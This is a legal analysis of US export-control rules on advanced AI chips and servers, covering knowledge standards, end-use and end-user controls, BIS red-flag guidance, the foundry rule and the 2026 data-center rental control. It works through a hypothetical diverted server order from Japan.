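A chipmaker that sells to a server maker in the United States usually isn't the exporter. General Prohibition Ten still covers the sale, because it applies to items that are "to be exported" as well as those that have already left. The chipmaker is liable if it knows that someone intends to divert those chips. If it doesn't know, BIS would have to argue that an ordinary domestic sale caused or aided the later violation. The same two rules apply to a reseller that sends the servers abroad, but the reseller is also strictly liable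 if it ships them without a required license. The chipmaker therefore has more to gain than the reseller from not knowing, although it may understand the chips and their market better than anyone else in the chain.

### End-use and end-user controls

Part 744 of the EAR restricts items because of who will receive them or what they are for, even when they could otherwise go to that country freely. General Prohibition Five makes it unlawful to "knowingly" export, reexport or transfer an item to an end use or end user that part 744 prohibits. The overview of part 744 by the Bureau of Industry and Security includes these older controls:

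- Sections 744.2 to 744.4 cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities.
- Section 744.21 covers military end uses and end users in China and several other countries. For China it applies to a list of specified items.
- Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence end uses and end users in China, Russia and other countries.

For each of them, the required knowledge is the seller's knowledge of the prohibited use or user. BIS once changed "know or have reason to know" in the nuclear control to "know", and explained in a footnote that this did not lessen anyone's responsibilities, because the definition of knowledge includes having reason to know.

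Of the older rules, the supercomputer control is the closest to AI hardware. The February 2025 version of BIS's § 744.23 requires a license for specified chips and computers if the seller has knowledge "at the time of export, reexport, or transfer" that they are for a supercomputer in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The list includes items less sensitive than the top AI chips, which need a license for China anyway. The rule covers installing, operating, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer as well as building one. A distributor that supplies ordinary processors as spares for a Chinese supercomputing center would therefore need a license if it knew what they were for. The new control on remote access also depends on knowledge.

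Section 744.23 contains one rule under which a seller needs a license because of what it does not know. If a seller of chipmaking equipment or materials knows that a factory in China makes chips but does not know whether it makes advanced ones, the seller needs a license for a specified range of items. The requirement does not apply if the seller finds out that the factory makes only older chips. The supercomputer control has no such rule, so a seller that is merely unsure about a supercomputer does not need a license under it.

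BIS can also impose a license requirement by telling a company that a particular customer presents an unacceptable risk of diversion. The company then has to apply for a license, regardless of what it thought about the customer, and must stop any goods already in transit. A company that has knowledge from another source is not excused just because it received no notice.

It is less clear whether the Entity List restrictions depend on knowledge. The list belongs to part 744, so the word "knowingly" in General Prohibition Five seems to apply. But in the FedEx case BIS treated unlicensed exports to listed organizations as violations, and nothing in Millett's account suggests BIS had to show that the original shippers knew who the recipients were. A seller would be unwise to rely on having missed a name on a public list as a defense.

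### Support by US persons

Section 744.6 restricts the activities of "US persons", including American citizens abroad, even when no American product is involved. According to the eCFR's *§ 744.6*, a US person needs a license to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities in specified places, or military intelligence in China and several other countries.

The knowledge requirement varies with the kind of support. A person who ships a foreign item must know that it "will be used" for one of these purposes. A person who performs a service, contract or job need only know that the work "may assist or benefit" one of them, which is much easier for BIS to prove. An American engineer who maintains a tenant's servers at a data center in Japan may be violating section 744.6 if the engineer knows that the tenant is a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even though nobody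 has exported anything.

The section also restricts Americans who ship or service certain items for advanced chip factories in China. BIS expects them to make checks that include reviewing public information, market data and end-use statements. But some chipmaking machines require a license "regardless of end use or end user", so an American who knowingly ships one to China needs a license even without knowing the factory's plans. The restrictions on chip factories exempt clerical staff and most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

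### What a vendor may do after it learns of a diversion

Suppose the server maker receives a repair request from Shanghai and recognizes the serial number from the Japanese order. If the original sale was lawful, it remains so. But the repair would be a new act, and the server maker now knows of a violation in connection with the machine, so section 764.2(e) forbids it to "service" the machine "in whole or in part". The section does not name software updates or spare parts, but supplying them for a diverted server is hard to distinguish from servicing it. Sending either to China may also need its own license.

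BIS has applied the same prohibition to aircraft. According to International Trade Insights, it published a list of planes connected with Russia and Belarus, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the purpose was "to put the world on notice". After that, a repair company could hardly claim not to know about a listed plane. A vendor that received the serial numbers of diverted servers from BIS would have similar difficulty claiming not to know about those servers.

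The case is harder if the server maker learns that 40 of the 256 servers are in Shanghai but not which ones. Any given server then has about a 16 percent chance of being in Shanghai. That is not a high probability, so the company could probably keep supporting individual servers on the order. But it could not safely refuse to look at the serial number or installation address on a repair request, because BIS could treat the refusal as willful avoidance.

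Under section 764.5(g), the vendor can tell BIS's enforcement office about the violation and ask for permission to repair, move or otherwise deal with the servers. The request must identify the items, the parties and the proposed work. A company that committed the original violation can also ask when it makes a voluntary self-disclosure, but permission does not cancel its liability for what it has already done. Bringing the servers back to the United States requires only a notice to the enforcement office.

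Reporting someone else's violation is generally voluntary, except when the vendor's own earlier statements have become untrue. Under section 764.2(g)(2), a company that made a representation in connection with an export must notify BIS immediately once it receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change. This test is objective, like the one BIS failed to add to the definition of knowledge. A server maker that named the Japanese company as the end user in its export documents could therefore have a duty to notify BIS before it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

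Applying these rules strictly could also shut down data centers that already hold doubtful chips, since the rules forbid using and storing them. When BIS confirmed the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, it added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that this applied only to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, so it would not help a company repairing smuggled servers.

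### The Japanese order under each provision

In the table, the cloud company takes delivery of all 256 servers in Japan and later sends them to Shanghai without a license. The fifth row changes one fact about the company's ownership.

| Actor and act | Provision | Is knowledge necessary? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company ships the servers to Shanghai | General Prohibition One and 764.2(a) | No | Civil liability, even if it was unaware of the license requirement |
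| Carrier flies them there | 764.2(b) | No, on the reading that the D.C. Circuit allowed | Civil liability, though an innocent carrier may receive only a warning |
| Distributor delivers the servers to the cloud company in Japan | General Prohibition Ten | Yes, of the intended violation, at delivery | Liable if it knew; otherwise only if delivery counts as causing or aiding |
| Server maker exports the servers to Japan | General Prohibition Ten | Yes, of the intended violation, at export | Liable if it knew; BIS might also argue that China was the ultimate destination |
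| Server maker exports to Japan, but the cloud company has a parent in Shanghai | 742.6 or 744.23, depending on the chip and the date | No under 742.6; yes under 744.23 | Under 742.6, liable even if it missed the parent |
| Chip designer sells the GPUs to the server maker in California | General Prohibition Ten and 764.2(b) | Yes under the first; no under the second | Liable if it knew; otherwise only if a domestic sale counts as causing or aiding |
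| Server maker repairs a server after learning that it is in Shanghai | 764.2(e) | Yes, of the past violation, at the time of the repair | Violation, unless BIS has given permission |
| American engineer maintains the servers for a military-intelligence agency in China | 744.6 | Yes, that the work may assist the agency | Violation without a license, even if the engineer exported nothing |

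## When BIS guidance says a seller must inquire

Many of the rules that could apply to the server maker depend on what it knew when it shipped. BIS advises sellers on how much to find out beforehand in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a short "know your customer" document that forms part of the published EAR. It has six steps:

1. Look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination.
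2. If there are any, inquire about them.
3. Do not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach the company.
4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags, so that senior officials can evaluate what they learn.
5. After the inquiry, reevaluate all the information and decide whether it explains the red flags.
6. If concerns remain, give up the sale or submit the information to BIS and wait.

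These steps have hardly changed since the EAR's 1996 rewrite. BIS used almost the same words on its website in 2008, although it introduced them as advice on the controls against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The list of red flags that follows the steps has changed much more. BIS withdrew its 2004 plan to expand the original 12, but since 2013 it has added 17, first for military and spacecraft parts and later for chips and supercomputers. It added eight of these in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

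### When a seller may take the customer's word

Under the central rule, in the second step, a seller has "no affirmative duty" to verify what the customer tells it or to "go behind" the customer's statements unless there are red flags or "an express requirement in the EAR". Suppose an established Japanese telephone company orders servers for its own data center in Osaka, and nothing about the order is unusual. The server maker can accept what the company says and repeat it in its export documents. It doesn't have to visit the data center or ask for a list of its users.

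Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire when a red flag appears in information "that comes to your firm". If a distributor knows something suspicious about a customer but does not tell the server maker, the server maker has no duty to investigate it.

This rule protects a seller only where liability depends on knowledge. If a server maker believes a customer's false statement about the customer's parent company, the server maker has followed the Supplement, but it can still be liable under section 742.6 if that parent is in China.

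It is also unclear how far the rule still covers AI hardware. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states in its summary that chip exporters, like foreign foundries and data centers, must carry out "robust due diligence" on the companies they supply, including looking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. If this is an "express requirement", a chip exporter has to check its customers even when it has seen no red flags. But the statement is in the November rule's introduction, and the new control on data centers applies only to a seller with "knowledge". A seller could argue that an introduction cannot create a duty that is missing from the regulation itself. The November rule is too recent for a court to have considered the question.

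Under the guidance in the EAR, a seller who sees a red flag must "check out the suspicious circumstances" and ask about the end use, end user or destination. BIS's web version, *Know your customer guidance*, goes further and tells sellers to "ensure" that these are appropriate. The EAR version does not require a guarantee, and no seller can guarantee what a buyer will do after delivery.

The duty also applies when the seller already plans to get a license. The EAR prohibit misrepresenting material facts in license applications and export documents, so a seller that copies a doubtful statement into its paperwork without checking it may commit a separate violation.

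### Self-blinding and what employees know

BIS's example of self-blinding is a company that instructs its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss the end use, end user or destination. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in a penalty case.

The prohibition concerns information that arrives "in the normal course of business", so it depends partly on what the company normally collects. A server maker that records the installation address for every warranty, but stops doing so for orders from Southeast Asia, is cutting off a normal flow of information. As worded, the prohibition doesn't cover a server maker that has always sold through distributors and never collected addresses. But BIS also tells companies not to "put on blinders", which is broad enough to cover a company that designed its sales system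 to avoid learning customers' names. It would be hard to prove why the company designed the system that way, because selling through distributors has ordinary commercial advantages.

In the fourth step, BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, a point the definition of knowledge leaves open. If a support engineer at the server maker learns that the installation address is an empty building, the company may be liable even if the engineer never told the export compliance department. BIS does not explain whether it can also combine several employees' separate doubts. The case law on corporate knowledge is more helpful on that question.

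BIS adds that a company without clear procedures for passing such information to senior officials "could be regarded" as self-blinding. This extends the idea of self-blinding considerably, because most disorganized companies are not trying to avoid learning anything. The charge is more convincing if compliance staff had asked for access to support records and management had refused.

### The legal force of the guidance

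The Supplement states, "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR", but it also tells sellers that they have a "duty" to check red flags. The two statements are compatible if the duty is read as advice on how to avoid having knowledge of a violation. The EAR's list of violations includes no general offense of failing to inquire. The server maker has not broken the knowledge-based rules if it ignores several warning signs but the servers stay in Japan with lawful users.

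If the servers end up in Shanghai, the company's failure to ask about the warning signs can become evidence against it. The company knew of those signs, so not asking may show conscious disregard or willful avoidance, from which BIS infers that the company was aware of a high probability that the servers would be diverted. BIS gave banks a similar warning in 2024. Under that guidance, according to the law firm Davis Polk, a bank can acquire knowledge under General Prohibition Ten by financing a transaction despite red flags.

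However, an ignored red flag does not by itself prove knowledge. BIS describes red flags as circumstances that should cause "reasonable suspicion", which is a much lower standard than a high probability. For example, "little or no business background" is a red flag even though most new companies are not smugglers. BIS says only that a seller that proceeds without explaining a red flag will "run the risk" of having had knowledge. The risk is greater when there are several red flags, or when one is hard to explain innocently.

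A seller that follows all six steps gets no formal immunity. But BIS says the seller "may proceed" if its inquiry explains the red flags, and BIS would then have trouble arguing that a seller acting in good faith was aware of a high probability of diversion. Under a strict-liability rule, the seller would still be liable, and its care would count only toward a lower penalty.

Some of the newer entries are hard to reconcile with the disclaimer that the guidance changes nothing. Under red flag 27, BIS treats two physically connected chip factory buildings as a single facility unless one of its advisory opinions resolves the issue, which is in effect a rule about what the EAR cover. Several other entries from December 2024 state that the seller "must resolve" the red flag before proceeding. A lawyer could cite the disclaimer to defend a company that proceeded without resolving a red flag, but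 it would be unwise to rely on that argument when planning a sale.

### Red flags for AI hardware

The original 12 red flags are general enough to apply to servers. They include a customer that declines routine installation or maintenance, one that offers cash for an expensive item normally bought on credit, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The December 2024 entries fit AI hardware sales more closely.

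Red flag 21 applies when the ultimate owner or user of an item is uncertain. In BIS's example, a distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that the supplier would ordinarily customize for the user or install. The distributor cannot be the real user, so the seller doesn't know who is. BIS says the concern is greatest for items whose user a seller would typically know, such as advanced computing items and supercomputers.

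Distributors routinely buy a few ordinary servers to stock for resale, but a distributor without a data center has no use of its own for 256 servers with eight GPUs each. If the distributor won't name its customer, the server maker has a red flag.

This partly reverses the rule about taking the customer's word. Usually a seller has to inquire only if it receives suspicious information, but under red flag 21 it also has to inquire when information is missing. The entry is less clear about cloud companies. The company in Japan will own the servers, but its tenants will use the computing power, and BIS does not specify whether tenants count as users of the "items". Since November 2026 a seller has had good reason to ask about the tenants anyway, because a license requirement can depend on who they are.

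Red flag 22 applies when a seller receives an order or request involving an item that would have needed a license, and the seller has reason to doubt that anyone obtained one. BIS gives the example of an item for which it would presumably have refused a license to that destination. Requests for repairs, installation and upgrades all count, so the repair request from Shanghai in the previous section would raise this red flag even if the server maker did not recognize the serial number. BIS now considers applications to send the H200 to China case by case, so an H200 in Shanghai may have a license, but a more powerful chip there would be much more suspicious. In either case, the customer should be able to identify the license or the company that obtained it.

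Companies on the Entity List can try to continue their business through a new firm, and red flags 24 and 25 are meant to help sellers detect this. Red flag 24 applies when a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company, particularly if the seller previously supplied that company with the same kind of item. Red flag 25 applies when a new customer asks for something that the seller designed or modified for a customer that is now listed. An order for an unusual rack and network configuration, identical to one that a listed company bought a year earlier, would raise red flag 25 even if the two companies shared no managers.

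Checking the new customer's name against the list would not reveal either connection. The seller needs to find out who runs the new company and have its own engineers compare the order with old ones. Suppliers in Southeast Asia face this problem now. In November 2026 Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States, including Megaspeed of Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If a new company ordered the same space and equipment soon afterward, the supplier would have to find out whether the old tenant was behind the order.

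### Owners on the Entity List

BIS added red flag 29 in the September 2025 rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It applies when a seller has knowledge that a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner, or an owner that is restricted because of its own shareholders. The seller has "an affirmative duty" to determine the percentage those owners hold. If the seller cannot determine it, the seller must get any license that a sale to those owners would require, unless a license exception is available.

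As worded, the duty begins only after the seller knows about such an owner, so it does not require a seller to search every customer's share register. But the 50 percent rule imposed strict liability, so a seller that never looked could be liable for missing a listed owner. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes the combined effect as an "affirmative responsibility" to determine ownership.

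The new duty lasted about six weeks, until BIS suspended the rule, including red flag 29, in November 2025. BIS later extended the suspension to January 2027, again including the changes to part 732, so the duty still does not apply. For now, BIS has returned to its older "legally distinct" standard, under which the restrictions generally apply only to the companies named. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* notes that BIS still expects sellers to assess red flags when they deal with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. A listed shareholder in the Japanese cloud company would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but its 50 percent stake would not automatically create a license requirement.

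The stay does not affect the separate requirement for buyers with a parent company in China. A seller of AI servers still needs to know where its customer's ultimate parent is based, even if no shareholder is on the Entity List.

Red flag 28, from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, concerns cloud companies that help foreign customers train AI models covered by ECCN 4E091, a classification for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule abolished that classification, so red flag 28 no longer applies to any models. In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions no change to red flags 21, 22, 24 or 25.

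### Letters from BIS

BIS can alert a seller to a problem before the seller notices it. Its July 2024 *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* describes several kinds of private notice that BIS sends to companies.

In a supplier-list letter, BIS names foreign companies that it considers a diversion risk, often because trade records show them shipping sensitive goods to Russia. In a red-flag letter, BIS warns a company that a particular customer may have unlawfully passed on the kind of goods the company sells. Neither letter creates a license requirement, but because the recipient has been told of the suspicion, it must look into the customer before selling to it again. The recipient may go ahead if it finds a convincing explanation. If it ships without asking and the goods are diverted, the letter would be strong evidence that the recipient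 consciously disregarded a known fact.

By contrast, BIS uses an "is informed" letter to impose a license requirement on a particular company. The recipient cannot avoid the requirement by investigating the customer and concluding that BIS is mistaken, because the requirement applies regardless of what the recipient knows. BIS can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

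On August 26, 2022, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a license before sending its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. BIS published the first general controls on AI chips six weeks later. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS could stop one server maker from supplying the cloud company in Japan while a competitor without a letter kept selling to it. The competitor would still have to deal with any red flags it saw, because not receiving a letter doesn't amount to approval.

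### The Japanese order, step by step

The distributor has ordered 256 servers for a four-month-old cloud company in Japan. The company's lack of business history is a weak red flag by itself, but the server maker should at least ask who founded the company and how it can afford the order.

Suppose a company in Hong Kong then pays the deposit, the customer declines installation and maintenance, and its technical director turns out to have worked for a company on the Entity List. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, lists payment from a third country by a company with no apparent connection to the sale as a red flag for freight forwarders, and it is just as relevant to a seller. The server maker's finance department may be the only one that knows about the payment, so it needs a way to report it to someone with the authority to hold the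 order.

| Warning sign | What to ask | Evidence that could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is four months old | Who owns and finances it? | Shareholder register, investment and loan agreements |
| The distributor gives only a delivery address | Where will the servers run, and who will own them? | Resale contract, data center lease, proof of sufficient power, site visit |
| A Hong Kong company pays the deposit | Why is it paying, and what does it get in return? | Financing agreement, ownership records of the payer |
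| The customer declines installation and maintenance | Who will do this work instead? | Contract with a qualified installer, inspection after delivery |
| The technical director worked for a listed company | Do the two companies still have a connection? | Employment records, comparison with the listed company's past orders |
| The customer has not named its tenants | Who will rent the servers, and how much computing power will they get? | Rental contracts, tenants' ownership records, a contractual limit on rentals |

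In the same slides, Kawasaki and colleagues advise sellers to research the customer using all available information, request an end-use certification and keep copies of everything. The certification is useful, but it is only another statement by the customer. A seller may rely on such statements when there are no red flags, but they cannot do much to resolve a red flag that already exists. Documents from a landlord, a bank or an electricity supplier are better evidence. Ownership needs particular care in Japan, because the public company register lists directors but not shareholders. The seller would have to get the shareholder register from the company and trace any corporate shareholders to their parents.

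BIS does not define how thorough an inquiry must be, and what is reasonable depends on what each seller can find out. The distributor has a contract with the cloud company and sees who pays, so it can be expected to meet the managers, examine the ownership documents and visit the site. The server maker may have no contact with the customer, but it can refuse to ship until the distributor provides the information. It also knows how much power its servers use. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 256 servers need roughly 2.6 megawatts before cooling. If the building at the delivery address has only an ordinary office power supply, the servers are going somewhere else. If the server maker could see that the power supply was too small, the distributor's word that it had "checked" the customer would not be enough.

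The tenants matter because of the November 2026 control. Morrison Foerster gives the control's threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centers. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips, or 95 of the 256 servers. Suppose the cloud company produces genuine contracts with Japanese businesses for 150 servers and has not yet rented out the remaining 106. If Chinese companies rented all 106, they would exceed the threshold. That possibility alone does not give the server maker knowledge. But if the cloud company's sales plan is aimed at customers in Shanghai, the server maker should ask for a binding limit on rentals to Chinese companies or apply for a license.

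Once the server maker has the answers, it has to reconsider them together. It could reasonably proceed if the Hong Kong company proved to be an independent lender, the customer had hired a qualified installer, the technical director had cut ties with the listed company, and the lease, ownership records and rental plans were consistent. If the shareholder register shows a parent company in Shanghai, the server maker has more than a suspicion and needs a license.

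The case is harder if the customer provides a credible lease but refuses to explain the payment from Hong Kong. The server maker might put the chance of diversion at 40 percent, which is probably too low to count as knowledge. The sixth step still applies, because BIS tells sellers to stop if they "continue to have reasons for concern", which is a stricter standard than the definition of knowledge. If the server maker shipped anyway, it would not necessarily violate a knowledge-based rule, but it would have to convince BIS that its estimate had been that low. To follow the guidance, it would hold all 256 servers and either cancel the order or send BIS everything it had learned, normally in a license application, and wait for an answer.

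## Chip rules and guidance that call for specific checks

Under BIS's general guidance, the server maker could take its customer's word until something looked wrong. Since January 2025, BIS has issued rules and guidance for AI chips that call for specific checks even when nothing looks wrong. The January 2025 foundry rule and the November 2026 data center rule are binding. The documents BIS published in May 2025 and May 2026 are guidance, though parts of them restate binding rules.

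### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry may not know what the chips it makes can do. From October 2023, BIS tried to address this with red flag 19, which covered orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged beside the processor). A foundry receiving such an order was supposed to suspect that it needed a license, whatever the customer claimed about the chip's performance.

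By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in ECCN 3A090, and the red flag did not cover them. A customer could order a chip just under the limit and then pay a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeded the limits. Some contracts barred the foundry from studying the design file, and even a foundry that could read the file might not be able to work out the chip's performance.

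The foundry rule starts from the opposite assumption. A foundry must presume that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" belongs in ECCN 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful chips, and that the designer intends it for data centers. The term covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, which includes the main processor in most new phones. Companies that package and test chips, known in the trade as OSATs, must make the same presumption. They can rebut it in three ways:

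- The chip comes from an "approved" designer, which BIS has vetted and listed by name, or from an "authorized" designer, which meets criteria set out in the rule.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

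BIS's original rule scheduled the transistor limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. BIS chose these measures because companies can verify them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

Suppose a start-up that is neither approved nor authorized asks a foundry in Taiwan for a chip with 28 billion transistors. If the foundry packages each chip separately, the count is below the limit and the presumption no longer applies. If the start-up wants two of the chips in one package, the total is 56 billion and the presumption still applies. If the start-up chooses its own packager, the foundry can rely on the transistor count only if that packager is on BIS's list.

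The "authorized" category was meant to keep ordinary business moving while BIS considered applications for approval. At first it included designers headquartered in Taiwan or in most US-allied countries, if they were not located in a D:5 country or Macau and had no ultimate parent there. Under the original text, from April 13, 2026, such a designer qualified only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. The foundry must collect a know-your-customer form from each authorized designer and report to BIS every quarter on what it supplies. BIS wrote that it wanted foundries to vet new customers before providing chips that might reach the control levels, and to report on newer customers that might pose a higher risk of diversion.

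These checks apply whether or not the foundry has "knowledge" or sees a red flag. A foundry that skips them has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item. If it then ships the chip without a license to a destination for which such items need one, it faces strict civil liability, even if it honestly believed the customer was designing a phone processor.

A foundry might be liable even if it does everything right. Rebutting the presumption that a chip is controlled doesn't change what the chip can do, so a foundry deceived by an approved designer may still have shipped a controlled chip without a license. But BIS would find it awkward to seek a large penalty from a company that had followed BIS's own procedure.

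BIS issued the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule in the same week. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that the foundry rule remained in effect while BIS declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule may have lasted partly because the chip industry had asked for something like it. BIS describes it as a response to public requests for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the limits, and a foundry can plan around a transistor count more easily than around a duty to inquire.

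In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to rebut for designers in countries where advanced chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and it depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Those designers could already use only the transistor-count routes. If the start-up with the 28-billion-transistor chip is in Singapore, its foundry may now need either BIS's approval of the start-up or a license before it can deliver the chips, while the same order from a start-up in Osaka would be much less of a problem.

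### The three documents of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS published three guidance documents on its website. None of them amended the EAR.

The first was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. At the time, the EAR did not generally restrict renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS pointed out that the older controls in part 744 could still apply if the resulting model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It described three situations in which a company with knowledge of such a use might need a license:

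- A seller ships chips to a cloud company that will train models for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- A cloud company that already has the chips starts using them for that purpose, which can count as an in-country transfer.
- A US person provides support or services for the training.

In each situation, the company had to know about the weapons or intelligence use, not just that the customer was Chinese. A seller of servers can seldom find out what a model will be used for, since the customer may not have decided, and the same model can draft advertisements and summarize intercepted messages. The policy statement therefore gave sellers a reason to ask about a cloud company's customers without making the answer decisive. The November 2026 rule later removed this difficulty for large rentals by basing the test on where the tenant is headquartered.

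The second document concerned chips designed in China. Under General Prohibition Ten, a company may not deal with an item while knowing of an export violation connected with it. BIS warned that Chinese chips powerful enough to reach the 3A090 limits had probably been designed with US software or made with US equipment, and that producing them had probably violated the EAR. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Before buying, using or servicing such a chip, a company should confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorized both sending the production technology from the designer to the factory and delivering the finished chips from the factory. BIS made an allowance for companies that obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

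BIS first stated in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with milder wording about the risks of using them. BIS had originally treated the violation as established, but under the new wording a violation still depends on the company's knowledge, and the guidance is evidence of that knowledge.

The third document dealt with US-designed chips diverted to China. BIS listed warning signs for sales to data centers and cloud companies. One was a customer with no history of buying advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another was a data center that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the equipment. BIS advised that, before dealing with a new customer, sellers examine its date of incorporation and ownership, obtain certifications of end use, and check that the data center could run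 what it had ordered.

Under the May 2025 advice, a seller should look up the ownership of every new customer for advanced chips and check the power supply of the building where the chips will be used, even if it has no reason for suspicion. Ignoring the advice would not itself break the law, but the seller would find it harder to explain afterward why it had not checked.

### Whether a published warning gives an industry knowledge

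The Ascend guidance raises a problem that the EAR's definition does not address. Suppose the cloud company in Japan already runs a cluster of Ascend 910C chips and asks the server maker to maintain it. The server maker has no information of its own about how Huawei obtained the chips, so its only reason to suspect a violation is the warning BIS published.

BIS has a good argument that this is enough. The definition requires awareness of a high probability, and a company can become aware without firsthand evidence if BIS announces that the chips are probably unlawful. BIS is also unusually well placed to know, because it issues the licenses. If the server maker reads the warning and services the chips without asking about authorization, it has consciously disregarded a fact known to it.

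The warning also applies to every chip of a named model, much as BIS's list of aircraft connected with Russia covered particular planes. A buyer of Ascend 910Cs can't easily argue that its chips probably have a different history unless the supplier produces a license.

The opposing argument begins with the words "known to a person". BIS has to prove what a particular company knew, and publishing a document does not prove that anyone there read it. A federal statute treats publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as notice of a document's contents to the people it affects, but BIS put the May 2025 documents on its website instead. Even formal notice would establish only that a company knew what BIS had written, not that Huawei or its suppliers had broken the law.

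A company might also read the warning and disagree with it. BIS did not publish the evidence for each chip, and a factory may have bought some of its machines lawfully before the controls began. If the server maker's engineers and lawyers investigated and sincerely concluded that BIS was mistaken, the company would know that BIS believed there had been a violation but would not believe it. The bribery law's exception for actual belief would protect the company. The EAR omit that exception, but BIS would still have to show that the company was aware of a high probability of a violation.

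A more general objection is that if a warning on a website automatically gave everyone knowledge, BIS would have something close to the reasonable-person test it proposed in 2004, without formally amending its regulations. BIS withdrew that proposal after companies opposed it. A small repair shop that had never heard of the guidance would then be liable because it should have read it.

In practice, the outcome probably depends on the company and on how specific the warning is. A large server maker has staff who read everything BIS publishes, so it would be hard to believe that they missed a document naming three Huawei chips. The Ascend guidance is almost enough by itself to establish that company's knowledge. The repair shop has a real defense, but would lose it once a customer or supplier sent it the document.

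The diversion guidance is much weaker evidence. It describes kinds of customer, and most customers of those kinds are presumably honest. Suppose one in ten new cloud companies with no purchases before October 2022 were fronts for Chinese buyers. A seller that knew this would have good reason to investigate each of them, but would not be aware of a high probability that any particular one was a front. To prove knowledge, BIS would need to show something about the particular customer, such as an unexplained payment or a building without enough electricity.

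### The May 2026 statement on Chinese parent companies

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued a statement confirming that advanced chips still need a license if the buyer is outside China but has a Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, and that the policy of not enforcing that rule did not suspend it.

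The statement is guidance, but it describes a binding license requirement that applies regardless of what the seller knows. A seller that fails to research ownership and misses a Chinese parent is therefore liable, so BIS did not need to order sellers to do that research. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises companies to add parent ownership and headquarters to their screening procedures and to settle both before shipment. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, gives similar advice to resellers and warns them not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

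An ordinary screening program would miss many of these buyers because it compares names and addresses with government lists, and a Japanese subsidiary of an unlisted Shanghai company does not appear on them. The seller has to trace the customer's ownership to its ultimate parent and find out where that parent is headquartered, which may not be where it is incorporated. A typical hard case is a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Shenzhen.

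The location of a buyer's parent company can also matter more than the location of the chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved exports of H200-class chips (defined by a TPP below 21,000 and a limit on memory bandwidth) from the United States to China and Macau to case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient has know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A sale of H200s to a company in Shanghai might therefore get a license, while a sale to its subsidiary in Osaka would probably be refused one.

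The statement's temporary relief for bona fide data center operators doesn't help a seller that shipped the chips without a license, and it doesn't allow anyone to ship more of them.

### Section 744.24 and rented computing power

The May 2026 statement covered chips that a Chinese-owned company buys, and the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends to chips that it rents. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. BIS published it as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately even though BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "SI" ("Super Intelligence") where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

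New section 744.24 requires a license to ship advanced chips or servers anywhere in the world if the shipper has "knowledge" that they are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. The section exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to display.

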